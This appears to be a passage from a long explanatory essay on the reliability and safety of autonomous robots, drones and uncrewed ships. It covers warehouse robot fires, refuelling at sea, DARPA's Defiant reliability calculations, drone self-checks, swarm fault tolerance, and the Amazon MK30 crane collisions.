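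Stopping a robot usually makes a warehouse safer, but a human override that turns off the sprinklers during a fire makes it more dangerous. Even experts can make this mistake. In 1990 Hampshire firefighters turned off the sprinklers at a burning office building in Basingstoke because they believed there were none in the roof, where the fire was. A judge later called the decision "a bad blunder". Staff sometimes need to turn sprinklers off, for example after a false alarm, so a sensible design would let them do so but restart the water automatically unless someone confirms that the fire is out.

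### Later fires at Erith and Incheon

Ocado had another fire in July 2021, at Erith in south-east London, after three robots collided on the grid. About 800 staff left the building. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records a call at 12:42 and a deep-seated fire that around 100 firefighters took until 02:17 to bring under control. But Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and that the site was operating again two days after the fire started. The company credits measures it introduced after Andover.

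The measures probably helped, but the two fires differed in other ways. The Erith fire started in the middle of the day with hundreds of people in the building, and by Ocado's account the sprinklers came on and staff followed the correct procedures. The collision also shows that robots can catch fire away from a charger.

Parked robots can make a fire more dangerous even if they did not start it. In July 2026, a fire broke out on the sixth floor of a warehouse in Incheon, South Korea, belonging to the online retailer Coupang. The floor below held hundreds of robots with about as much battery capacity as 20 electric cars. Lee (2026), in *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges*, reports that firefighters prioritized keeping the fire away from that floor. They largely succeeded, though they needed about 61 hours to control the fire. Within days, Coupang said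 the cause was still unknown. Lee Young-ju, a professor of fire safety, cautioned that the batteries were a small part of the combustible material in the building.

### Refuelling a ship with nobody aboard

An uncrewed diesel ship has to connect a fuel hose to another ship while both move with the waves. A failure could spill fuel or make the ships collide. Crews on both ships normally handle the lines and hoses. Putting people aboard an uncrewed ship to do this can be dangerous in rough seas, and the ship's designers then have to provide for their safety.

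DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to refuel vessels at sea without people on the receiving vessel. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) describes the first trial, in which one experimental vessel, *Mariner*, supplied another, *Ranger*. *Ranger* passed a lead line to *Mariner*, which sent back a refuelling probe. The probe connected to a receiving station on *Ranger*, and *Mariner* pumped water through it while the people on *Ranger* only watched.

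In September 2025 the agency repeated these steps with the prototype *Defiant*, a 55-metre ship with no accommodation for people. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* reports that nobody was aboard. The method still relies on a crew on the supplying ship, and the trial again used water. Water is a sensible choice for testing the connection because a leak does no harm, but a test with water cannot show how well the equipment contains a fuel spill. Neither of DARPA's descriptions covers what happens after the pumping. In service, an uncrewed ship would also have to release the hose quickly if the two ships drifted apart.

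The US Navy has refuelled the uncrewed vessel *Seahawk* at sea with real fuel, but with more help from people. In April 2026 an oiler passed *Seahawk* about 2,600 litres of diesel through lines and hoses from the oiler's stern, according to DTR's *Seahawk USV in at-sea milestone* (2026). On 11 September the destroyer USS *Chafee* refuelled it. Barrett (2026), in *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*, notes that this required putting people aboard *Seahawk*, which DARPA's design is meant to avoid.

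The Navy probably accepted this because it wanted uncrewed vessels in service soon. An officer quoted in Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment* said that *Seahawk* had to keep up with a carrier strike group. By mid-October the Navy had sent an uncrewed vessel out with one for the first time, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026).

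In another Navy trial, in August 2026, a support ship towed a floating dock that caught a small uncrewed boat, the T38, connected a fuel probe and later released the boat. Seapower's *Naval Warfare Center Showcases Unmanned Refueling at Sea* (2026) reports about 100 connections over several days and 400 gallons (about 1,500 litres) of fuel. People operated the system remotely, and delays in the control link made precise steering difficult, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out a System to Refuel USVs at Sea*.

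| Trial | Receiving vessel | Liquid | Work at the receiving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | *Ranger* | Water | Automatic, with observers aboard |
| September 2025 | *Defiant* | Water | Automatic, with nobody aboard |
| August 2026 | T38 | Fuel | Remote operators |
| September 2026 | *Seahawk* | Fuel | People aboard |

None of these four trials combined real fuel with a receiving vessel that operated autonomously. The team behind the towed dock plans to try this next, in one continuous sequence from approach to departure. The 100 connections are the only figure from the trials that bears on reliability, and a few days of testing off Virginia provide little evidence about wear or performance in heavy seas.

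### What each protection covers

Spacing limits how far a fire spreads but cannot save the vehicle that catches fire first. *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024), a guide that applies the insurer FM Global's recommendations to robot storage grids, includes sample layouts with nothing stored beneath the chargers. Where the containers lack solid walls, the layouts also leave gaps 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide through the grid. At Andover, the faulty charger stood at the edge of a grid full of groceries.

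In the sample layouts, smoke detected near the chargers automatically cuts their power and stops the robots on the grid. Smoke detected above the grid instead sends the robots back to the docking area. This presumably clears the way for firefighters, but a burning robot could carry the fire to where the others are gathering. The guide does not specify which command takes priority if both sets of detectors sense smoke.

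Isolation, or cutting the electrical supply, stops overcharging and prevents contacts from heating and arcing, but it cannot stop thermal runaway because the energy is already in the battery.

Quarantine keeps a suspect battery away from chargers, vehicles and buildings, but it works badly if people treat it as ordinary storage. Technical Safety BC's *Disconnected Electrical Vehicle Charger in Storage Catches Fire* (2025) describes chargers of the same make as the one in New Westminster that stood unmonitored in a yard for months with their batteries still 70–80% charged. One caught fire, possibly after water got in. In a self-maintaining fleet, a robot with a damaged battery will drive itself to a charger as usual. Dispatch software could instead send any robot that has crashed or overheated to an isolated bay, provided the robot reports what happened.

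Operators can also reduce the risk in the battery itself. Lee Duck-hwan, a chemistry professor whom Lee interviewed, recommends keeping batteries at a lower charge where possible, because a fuller battery is more likely to catch fire. The partial charging that shortens queues would therefore also reduce the fire risk. The warehouse-robot company AutoStore has switched to a more fire-resistant type of battery in its newer robots, mainly because it charges faster.

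Fire-test standards are more developed for fixed batteries than for the vehicles parked beside them. The main test method, UL 9540A, applies to "battery energy storage systems", such as a large battery that supplies a depot. Under the previous edition, a product that passed a single-unit test needed no further testing. *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing*, by Schraiber and Schwalb, explains that the sixth edition adds a large-scale test for non-residential systems, which a product must pass even if it did well in the smaller tests. The testers ignite the gases from the failing cells to start a fully developed fire.

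In such tests the burning unit's own detection and suppression systems are typically off, and the fire must not spread to the next unit, according to Energy-Storage.news' *UL9540A* (2026). The new edition came out in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2026 edition of NFPA 855, the US installation standard for fixed batteries, makes large-scale fire testing mandatory. An operator could use the method to work out how far apart to park its robots, but neither standard requires that. Building rules also leave gaps. In 2024 South Korea tightened its sprinkler and water-supply requirements for new warehouses only, so the Incheon building did not have to meet them.

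## Inspection and repair without a mechanic

An operator without a mechanic can buy vehicles that need no repair until the mission ends, let vehicles diagnose themselves and withdraw from service, or have machines do the repairs. These approaches are at very different stages of development. Small boats powered by wind and sun already spend months on the water, but reported passages by the best-known attempt at a larger ship lasted only about five days. Self-diagnosis is routine for batteries but mostly a research topic for everything else. Commercial docks can swap a battery, but robots that replace their own broken limbs exist only in laboratories.

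### A ship that should run for a year

The prototype ship *Defiant* is the clearest attempt to avoid repairs at sea. DARPA's *No Manning Required, Ship (NOMARS)* (2020), the call for proposals behind it, asked for a vessel that could operate there for 12 months without anyone touching it. Depot workers would service it between voyages, much as ground crews service aircraft.

Some equipment will fail in a year at sea, so the designers gave the ship spare capacity by spreading power generation around the hull and adding large batteries and propulsion units in pods. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls this "graceful degradation", meaning that the ship should still meet its requirements at 15 knots or more after a year of accumulating failures.

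Ryan Maatta, an engineering manager at the ship's builder, Serco, described the goal as 90% reliability at sea for a year, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*. Engineers often model reliability with the formula

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $R(t)$ is the probability that the ship lasts $t$ hours without a failure that ends its mission, and $\lambda$ is the number of such failures per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the goal requires $e^{-8760\lambda} = 0.9$. $\lambda$ is therefore about 0.000012, and the mean time between mission-ending failures, $1/\lambda$, is about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years.

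This means that a navy keeping 95 such ships at sea all year should expect about ten mission-ending failures, not that each ship would run for nine and a half years. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, but seals and bearings wear, so the real rate probably rises during the voyage.

Individual parts would have to be even more reliable. If the ship had 50 parts and the failure of any one would end the mission, each would need a mean time between failures of about 4.2 million hours.

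The goal may be much easier than this, however, because Serco and DARPA have also described it as 90% *availability*, the share of time for which a ship is in working order. DARPA's 2020 call uses that word, and so did Maatta when he spoke to TWZ for *Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration* (2025). A ship can break down often and still have high availability if its software or a remote operator can restart it quickly:

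| Meaning of the 90% goal over a year | Mean time between failures needed |
|---|---|
| 90% of ships have no mission-ending failure | 83,000 hours |
| Ships work 90% of the time on average, and a failed ship stays broken until the voyage ends | 41,000 hours |
| Ships work 90% of the time on average, and every failure lasts one day | 216 hours |

A ship that works 90% of the time could break down for a day after every nine days of work. That might be acceptable for a patrol in open water, but a ship that loses power for a day near a coast or a shipping lane is a hazard. A safety engineer would therefore need to know how often the ship stops and for how long, which can't be worked out from the percentage alone.

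### *Defiant*'s trials so far

*Defiant* left Washington state in September 2025 and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days to reach Port Hueneme, California. After a week of tests there, it sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month, according to DARPA's log of the trials. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026. In late March it was in final acceptance trials for its navigation and machinery-control software. As of late November, the log had no later entries and no result from a long endurance trial.

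The two voyages total about 230 hours under way, assuming both averaged the first passage's speed of just over nine knots. Suppose nothing serious went wrong in that time. A ship with a mean time between failures of only 1,000 hours would have a 79% chance of doing as well, but about a one in 6,000 chance of lasting a year. The voyages show that *Defiant* can cross open ocean by itself, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could last a year.

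A longer trial would help less than one might expect. DARPA's 2020 call gave the length of the final demonstration as at least 12 months in one place and three months in another, and by 2022 the plan was three months. A ship with a mean time between failures of 10,000 hours would have an 81% chance of getting through three months without a failure and a 42% chance of getting through a year. To demonstrate 90% reliability with the usual 95% confidence by testing alone, the Navy would have to send 29 ships to sea for a year and see none fail.

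Maatta told TWZ in April 2025 that the ship had met its requirements, including the year at sea. It was still in dockside trials, so he was presumably referring to design calculations and component tests. More recent descriptions are less ambitious. Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a supplier's press release from November, puts the ship's time at sea without people at up to 90 days.

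That supplier, Arc, will provide new power-management and electrical systems. *Defiant* is also a candidate for testing a new kind of generator, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026). Both changes may improve the ship, but they make its earlier voyages less useful as evidence because those voyages tested different equipment.

The Navy has tested engines for longer than DARPA has reported running the whole ship. Congress required engines for large uncrewed vessels to run for 720 hours without maintenance or human intervention, and six engine systems had passed by the end of 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). Rolls-Royce (2026) announced that the Navy had certified two of its engine families for uncrewed vessels under similar rules for 30-day deployments.

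A 30-day engine test covers about a twelfth of *Defiant*'s one-year goal. An engine that failed every 2,000 hours on average would pass a 720-hour test 70% of the time but would have about a 1% chance of running for a year without failing. Several engines can share the hours, which reduces the wear on each. But an engine test on land doesn't cover the steering, the sensors or the effects of salt water on the wiring.

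Smaller vessels have gone further, partly because they have much less machinery. *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that six 33-foot Saildrone Voyagers, powered by wind and sun, worked on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026. The solar-powered *Lightfish* crossed the Atlantic and reached Portugal in September 2025, while a team from NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy technology centre, monitored it around the clock. These boats can run for months without a diesel engine. But a boat can visit a port for service and then rejoin the others, so a season-long deployment doesn't prove a season without repairs.

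### Spare units and shared causes

Since no affordable trial can prove a year's reliability, designers have to calculate it from the reliability of the parts. DARPA told bidders to do this for every critical system and combine the results. The calculated reliability depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently.

Suppose a ship has two generators but needs only one, and each has a 10% chance of failing during the voyage. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

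If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Each generator also has a 9% chance of failing by itself, so the chance that both do is 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%. The total chance of losing both is about 1.8%. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that share a cause.

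Extra generators reduce the independent failures and leave the shared ones untouched:

| Generators, of which one is enough | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A designer who assumed that four generators fail independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100. After the second generator, money is probably better spent on removing shared causes of failure, for example with separate fuel tanks or generators of different designs.

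The ship's reliability also depends on how many generators it needs. If it had four and needed three, it would fail whenever two broke down. The chance of that is 5.2% even if the failures are independent, so four generators can be worse than two.

The generators proposed for *Defiant* are four 200-kilowatt units made by Hyliion. An operator can spread such units around a ship so that a fire or flood in one compartment is less likely to disable them all. But all four would burn the same marine diesel and share a basic design, so bad fuel or a design flaw could still stop every one.

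Redundancy also hides faults. If one of two generators fails and the other takes over, the ship keeps sailing normally but has no spare. Unless something detects the first failure, it becomes a latent fault, and the mission ends when the second generator fails.

### Checks that a vehicle runs on itself

A vehicle's self-check can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm about a healthy part. Engineers measure missed faults with the detection rate, the share of real faults that the check finds, and false alarms with the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy vehicles that it flags.

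Even a good pre-flight check raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose one drone in 1,000 has a fault, and the check detects 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy drones. In 100,000 checks, it will find 90 faulty drones, miss 10 and flag 999 healthy ones, so about 11 of every 12 alarms will be false. A fleet of 50 drones that each fly ten times a day would have about five false alarms a day. With no mechanic on site, each flagged drone would stay grounded until someone came to look at it.

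The operator would then be tempted to make the check less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 70%, the same 100,000 checks would produce only about 100 false alarms, but 30 faulty drones would take off instead of 10.

Repeating a check before grounding a drone helps prevent false alarms from random sensor noise but does little to catch missed faults. If no sensor responds to a hairline crack in a propeller, the software will miss it on every flight. The crack will remain until it breaks the propeller or somebody inspects the drone. If somebody inspects the drone every three months, a fault that the sensors can't detect would last 45 days on average, or 450 flights for a drone that flies ten times a day.

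NASA's *Fit2Fly Aims to Make Future Drones Safe and Reliable* describes an attempt to have drones check themselves before and during each flight. Garry Qualls, who co-led the research, argued that delivery drones and air taxis cannot rely on a person to inspect them before every departure, as is usual practice. He said that having three mechanics spend 30 minutes on an air taxi wherever it landed would ruin the business.

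In NASA's scheme, a drone checks itself before take-off. If it finds a problem, it assesses whether it can still fly the planned mission safely. It also detects faults during the flight and, where necessary, lands somewhere safe. It logs technical data that other operators can see.

The researchers' main example is a lost radio link, which could mean a broken radio or poor reception. A drone that identifies a dead zone may safely continue, and its report warns other operators. If it mistook a broken radio for a dead zone, it would fly on with a fault. They found that just two radio channels provided almost all the information needed.

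NASA started the project in 2017 as exploratory research and has since built prototypes and run several tests. Its account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it supports the idea that drones can diagnose some faults, but not that they could replace a mechanic. The products on sale are narrower in scope. The battery check in DJI's docks, for example, requires little more than counting charge cycles and measuring the battery's condition.

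A ship in mid-ocean can't withdraw from service, so its software has to manage any fault. DARPA's 2020 call describes a network of sensors that would track the ship's condition and adjust how it runs as equipment degrades, while people on shore watch and help diagnose problems. In October 2020, DARPA gave two companies, Barnstorm Research and TDI Technologies, contracts to develop such methods, according to Naval Technology.

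Arc calls its new electrical system for *Defiant* "self-healing". The company says the system can resolve faults without people and that operators can start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that used to need a technician. This could turn a failure that ends a mission into a short interruption. But restarting after a short circuit can send current back into a damaged cable, so the software has to distinguish a brief disturbance from lasting damage without a technician on the spot who might see scorch marks.

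### Repairs by machine

Battery swapping is the most mature form of automated repair. The battery wears out predictably, has a standard shape and comes out through an opening made for the purpose, so a mechanism such as the one in DJI's Dock 4 can repeat the same movement every time without first finding a fault. The mechanism still needs some way to check the new battery. Kiwibot's staff installed a defective one before the Berkeley fire, and a machine can do so just as easily.

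Most other parts are harder to replace. To change a drone's motor, a machine would have to undo screws, disconnect and reconnect cables and then test the result. *Defiant*'s designers divided its major systems into modules that people can replace using the equipment of an ordinary yacht yard. DARPA's 2020 call also raised the possibility of automating some of the depot work.

Researchers at Columbia University have tried a more radical approach, a robot made entirely of identical parts, which replaces any that fail. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) calls each part a Truss Link. It is a 280-gram bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a battery inside and a magnetic connector at each end. One link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but three can form a triangle that steers around obstacles, and six can form a tetrahedron that topples over them.

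In the main experiment, six separate links joined in stages to form a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. In another demonstration, a tetrahedron dropped a dead link, found another and attached it in the same place. When the work appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025, Columbia Engineering described the robots as able to "grow" and "heal".

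Wyder and colleagues call their results "nascent". In every physical demonstration, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a scripted sequence of movements. The demonstrations therefore showed that the robots could make the repair, but not that they could find the dead link or decide to replace it. The team also built the test course with a ledge and an obstacle that helped the flat shape fold into a tetrahedron.

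The method would be hard to transfer to a working drone. Truss Links can join at almost any angle because their magnets carry no power or data between them, but a drone's motor needs both. Weight is also a problem, because as a structure grows, its weight rises faster than the strength of its joints. Three-dimensional structures with more than four connectors at one point are also more likely to fall apart. A drone that loses an arm in flight will crash, whereas a crawling robot that loses a link can stop and pick up another. The nearer-term application is probably a fleet whose robots have a few standard modules that a machine at the depot can exchange.

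### Losing the second opinion

The main objection to self-certification is that it removes an independent check. Suppose a drone's self-check and a mechanic each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both, compared with 10% when there is no mechanic. If a tenth of their misses share a cause, 1.8% get past both, as with the two generators, and removing the mechanic still lets through more than five times as many faults.

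A self-check may also rely on incorrect information. If the software still has an aged battery's original capacity recorded, a self-check using that figure will pass the battery. A mechanic who timed a full discharge would find the error, because that test doesn't rely on the drone's estimate.

Commercial pressure is another concern, because the company that sets the alarm threshold also loses money whenever a drone is grounded. NASA proposes sharing the logs so that regulators and other operators can verify how a drone behaved. This would expose a company that ignored warnings, but the logs would not include a fault that no sensor detected.

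Supporters of automated checks can argue that software inspects vehicles far more often than people do and doesn't skip steps, as people may when they are tired or late. This argument is strong when sensors can detect the fault. If a self-check found 80% of such faults on each flight and its misses were random, it would usually catch a failing motor within two flights. A mechanic who visited every three months would be better at spotting the fault but would arrive, on average, 450 flights later.

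However, software that inspects every vehicle the same way also repeats its mistakes across the fleet, whereas mechanics' mistakes vary from day to day. If the software cannot recognise a particular type of crack, it will pass every drone that has one.

Frequent self-checks and occasional human inspections work better together than either does alone. Suppose sensors can detect 70 out of 100 faults. Self-checks alone would leave the other 30 in place until something broke, while quarterly inspections alone would leave all 100 in place for weeks. With both, self-checks would find most of the 70 within a few flights, and a mechanic would find most of the 30 at the next inspection.

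The second check does not always have to come from a person. A camera in the dock could photograph the propellers after each landing, and software that takes no data from the drone could check the images for damage. This system would still need its own tests, because a dirty lens might make every propeller look undamaged.

Operators can also measure how often a self-check misses faults by fitting faulty parts, such as a nicked propeller, to a drone on a test stand. The arithmetic is the same as for *Defiant*, but the test is far cheaper. If the check detects 29 such faults in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of faults of that kind. The result would not cover kinds of damage that nobody thought to test.

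## How faults spread through a swarm and into its replacements

A fault in one vehicle can also harm working vehicles. Robots in a swarm steer by their neighbours, so a robot that stops moving or sends false data can hold back or mislead the ones around it. Vehicles in a fleet share software, routes and a dispatcher, and the dispatcher may send the next vehicle into the hazard that destroyed the previous one.

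### How a swarm drifts towards a beacon

Simple rules can make a group do something that none of its members can do alone. *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) describes ten small wheeled robots, called e-pucks, that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot turns away from anything that comes too close. If it has not done so for 2.5 seconds, it heads for the middle of the group, which it locates from the other robots' infrared flashes. A robot lit by the beacon also keeps slightly further from its neighbours than an unlit one does.

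The robots at the front block the light from those behind, so only the front robots keep the larger distance. They move away from the robots behind them, and those robots then follow because they head for the middle of the group. The group drifts towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute.

No single robot can locate the beacon, because its sensor only detects whether the light reaches it. The swarm's drift towards the beacon is an emergent behaviour, meaning that it arises from interactions between the robots and is not programmed into any one of them. It takes at least five robots, so an engineer who tested a single e-puck robot would not see the drift or how it fails.

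### Half-failed robots

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, concluded that a robot that has partly failed could do more harm than one that has failed completely. They studied a swarm whose robots keep together by radio and surround a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. They considered how six kinds of robot failure would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer move but might still be transmitting.

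Such a robot keeps broadcasting its presence. Its neighbours treat it as a member of the group and turn back when they start to lose contact with it, so it acts as an anchor. A robot that loses all power does the swarm the least harm, because it sends nothing and the others drive round it like any other obstacle.

This was mostly reasoning, with some support from simulations. Bjerknes and Winfield tested the idea on their ten e-pucks. They made one or two robots fail, either completely or in the motors only, and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear. They did ten runs of each kind:

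| Failed robots | Mean time to get clear (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same spot) | 328 |
| One, completely dead | 387 |
| Two, completely dead | 453 |
| One, motors only | 879 |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 |

The times varied so much between runs that the extra minute for one dead robot could be chance, but the extra nine minutes for a robot with failed motors is much too large for that. The nine-minute figure understates the harm because it leaves out four of the ten runs, in which the swarm broke down completely. In the other six, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

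### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness. They thought this robustness "comes for free" with the design because a swarm has plenty of spare robots. Bjerknes and Winfield challenged that conclusion because a larger swarm also takes longer to escape from a partly failed robot.

On average, the swarm has to move half its own width to leave a failed robot behind. Its width grows with the square root of the number of robots, $N$, and its speed falls in proportion to the same square root. The time to get clear is half the width, $d/2$, divided by the speed, $v$, so it is proportional to $N$:

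$$t_s = \frac{d}{2v} = S N$$

The measured time for ten robots was 879 seconds, so $S$ is 87.9 seconds per robot. At that rate, a swarm of 40 would need nearly an hour, during which more of its robots would fail.

Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the swarm can cope as long as at least $k$ robots, or 90% of them, still work. The chance of this is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} r^i (1-r)^{N-i}, \qquad r = e^{-t_s/M}$$

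Here $r$ is the chance that one robot lasts until the swarm is clear, and $M$ is the mean time before a robot fails. They took $M$ to be eight hours, from a study that tracked 13 robots over two years, and then tried 24 hours. Their formula gives these results:

| Robots | Time to get clear (minutes) | Failures the swarm can take | Chance of coping, $M$ = 8 hours | Chance of coping, $M$ = 24 hours |
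|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 97% | over 99% |
| 20 | 29 | 2 | 89% | 99% |
| 40 | 59 | 4 | 51% | 98% |
| 80 | 117 | 8 | under 1% | 83% |

An operator with 40 unreliable robots would therefore gain far more by improving them than by buying another 40.

The exact percentages are not very reliable. Nobody tested a swarm of more than ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield call the 90% rule their best estimate from limited evidence. The model also treats every failure as the worst kind, so a swarm in which some robots failed completely would do better than it predicts. The general trend is more convincing, at least for robots that have to move as a group. Warehouse robots that each carry their own load don't hold one another back in this way, although a broken one can still block the route.

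An earlier formula by Winfield and Nembrini shows how much the assumptions matter. It assumes that a single half-failed robot always stops the swarm, and for one set of failure rates it gives an ideal swarm size of three or four robots. Winfield and Nembrini attached a "clear health warning" to this result. In the later trials, contrary to the formula's assumption, the ten e-pucks always got away from one half-failed robot.

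### Finding and removing a faulty robot

*Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) points out that adding robots cannot solve the problem of partially failed ones. The swarm has to deal with them actively.

The simplest way may be to make a partly failed robot fail completely. A robot that orders its wheels to turn but measures no movement could switch off its own transmitter. Judging by the e-puck trials, this would cut the time to get clear from 879 seconds to about 387. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, a paper from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, mentions a broader proposal by a researcher named Sterritt to build a programmed death into autonomous machines, like the one that removes diseased cells from the body.

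A robot with a faulty controller may be unable to diagnose itself, so its neighbours have to. Bjerknes and Winfield cite a method inspired by fireflies, in which working robots detect failed ones from their flashing and physically remove them. A robot with dead motors might keep flashing normally and pass this check. In Millard's approach, a robot uses internal models to predict how a healthy neighbour would move and compares this with what the neighbour does. This could detect dead motors, provided the robot could also tell a stuck neighbour from one that had a good reason to wait.

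*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) argues that many faults develop gradually, so a swarm should resolve them while they are still harmless, as predictive maintenance does for other machines. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a failure. The method should suit a self-charging fleet because its vehicles already return regularly to charge. But withdrawing a vehicle early reduces its working time, and the method cannot help with a fault that comes without warning, such as a broken connector.

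### Robots that send false data

False data can be harder to deal with than dead motors because a robot may act on the data and also pass it on to other robots. A robot with dead motors still reports its position correctly.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigated a drone that left a swarm of 540. The operator, the manufacturer and the developers of the control software agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. Its software calculated that it was descending and applied thrust to climb. At 196 metres it was outside its geofence, the software boundary meant to contain it, and its motors cut out automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the area reserved for the flight.

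The other drones did not climb with it. If they had been copying its height, as drones that follow a leader might, one worn motor could have taken the whole formation out of its airspace. TII's paper argues that a swarm should therefore check every member's data against the others' and discount a faulty member before the harm spreads. The paper includes no measurements of how well this works or what resources it takes, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

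Suppose five drones report the height of their formation as 49, 50, 50, 51 and 150 metres. The average, 70 metres, is badly wrong, but the median, or middle value, is 50 and would stay close to the truth even if two of the five reports were false. A median needs $2f + 1$ reports to withstand $f$ false ones. If a faulty drone can send different values to different neighbours, the drones may not even agree on what it reported. Computer scientists have proved that a group then needs at least $3f + 1$ members to reach agreement despite $f$ such drones, unless digital signatures prove who sent what. Without signatures, a group needs four members to tolerate one such drone and 31 to tolerate ten.

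The extra messages use radio capacity and battery charge. If each of 40 drones sends its reading to all the others, every round takes 1,560 messages, compared with 240 if each sends to six neighbours. The drones also have to wait for the replies before they act.

More seriously, voting discards true reports from a minority of drones. The first drone to detect a new crane would be the only one reporting it, so the others would outvote it. A safer design would let a single report make the whole group more cautious and require several reports to lift the caution, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of 40 drones raised a false alarm on one flight in 1,000, the group would have at least one on about 4% of its flights.

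Voting also fails when most members make the same error. In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon because their laser height sensors falsely detected the ground in rain. The drones shut down their propellers at more than 200 feet (61 metres), according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that a software update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain. Five MK30s voting in the same rain could have wrongly agreed that they had all landed.

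### Two drones and one crane

Identical vehicles can also repeat the same mistake one after another. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. According to the NTSB's account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding area twice a day and found no obstacles at 06:58 that morning. Workers put up the crane about two kilometres from the delivery centre between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday. The crane reached about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet.

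The first drone hit the crane at 09:49. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and was still assessing what had happened when the second drone hit at 09:58. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

The second drone was probably making an ordinary delivery that nobody stopped, rather than automatically replacing the first. NTSB Reports records that it switched on at 09:40, nine minutes before the first collision, but didn't leave the delivery centre until 09:56, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. If Amazon's software had held departures on that route as soon as a drone's data stopped, the second drone would have stayed on the ground.

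The NTSB's accounts give no probable cause and do not explain why neither drone steered round the crane. The day after the collisions, Amazon said it would resume deliveries one day later, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Federal investigations had only just begun. Amazon knew about the crane by then and could keep its drones away from it. But unless the company also knew why the drones had failed to avoid it, they might have hit the next unexpected crane too.

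### When to block a replacement

A dispatcher should not replace a lost vehicle until somebody has explained the loss, because the replacement may face a much higher risk than normal. Suppose a drone has a one in 10,000 chance of being lost on a normal flight, and half of all losses have a cause that would also destroy the next drone, such as a crane on the route. After an unexplained loss, the next drone on that route has about a 50% chance of being lost, 5,000 times the normal risk. Even if only one loss in 20 had such a cause, the risk would be 500 times the normal one.

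Software that automatically replaces a lost drone can lose the replacement to the same fault. If it launched another drone every five minutes and a person took half an hour to notice, the operator could lose six more.

The block has to cover every plausible cause. If the cause is a crane, closing the route is enough. After the first Oregon crash, closing the route would have achieved little, because it can rain on any route. The operator would have had to ground every drone with the same software update, at least in wet weather.

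Real losses would rarely trigger the rule. At one loss in 10,000 flights, a fleet of 50 drones that each fly ten times a day would lose one every 20 days. Temporary losses of contact are probably far more common. If they affected one flight in 500, the same fleet would have one a day. The software could therefore close the route at once and reopen it automatically when the missing drone reported again. If the drone stayed silent, a person would have to find out why before sending another. That person would need evidence, such as the wreck or the flight log, because a busy dispatcher might otherwise record "battery fault" without checking and resume flights.

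### Orlando, 21 December 2024

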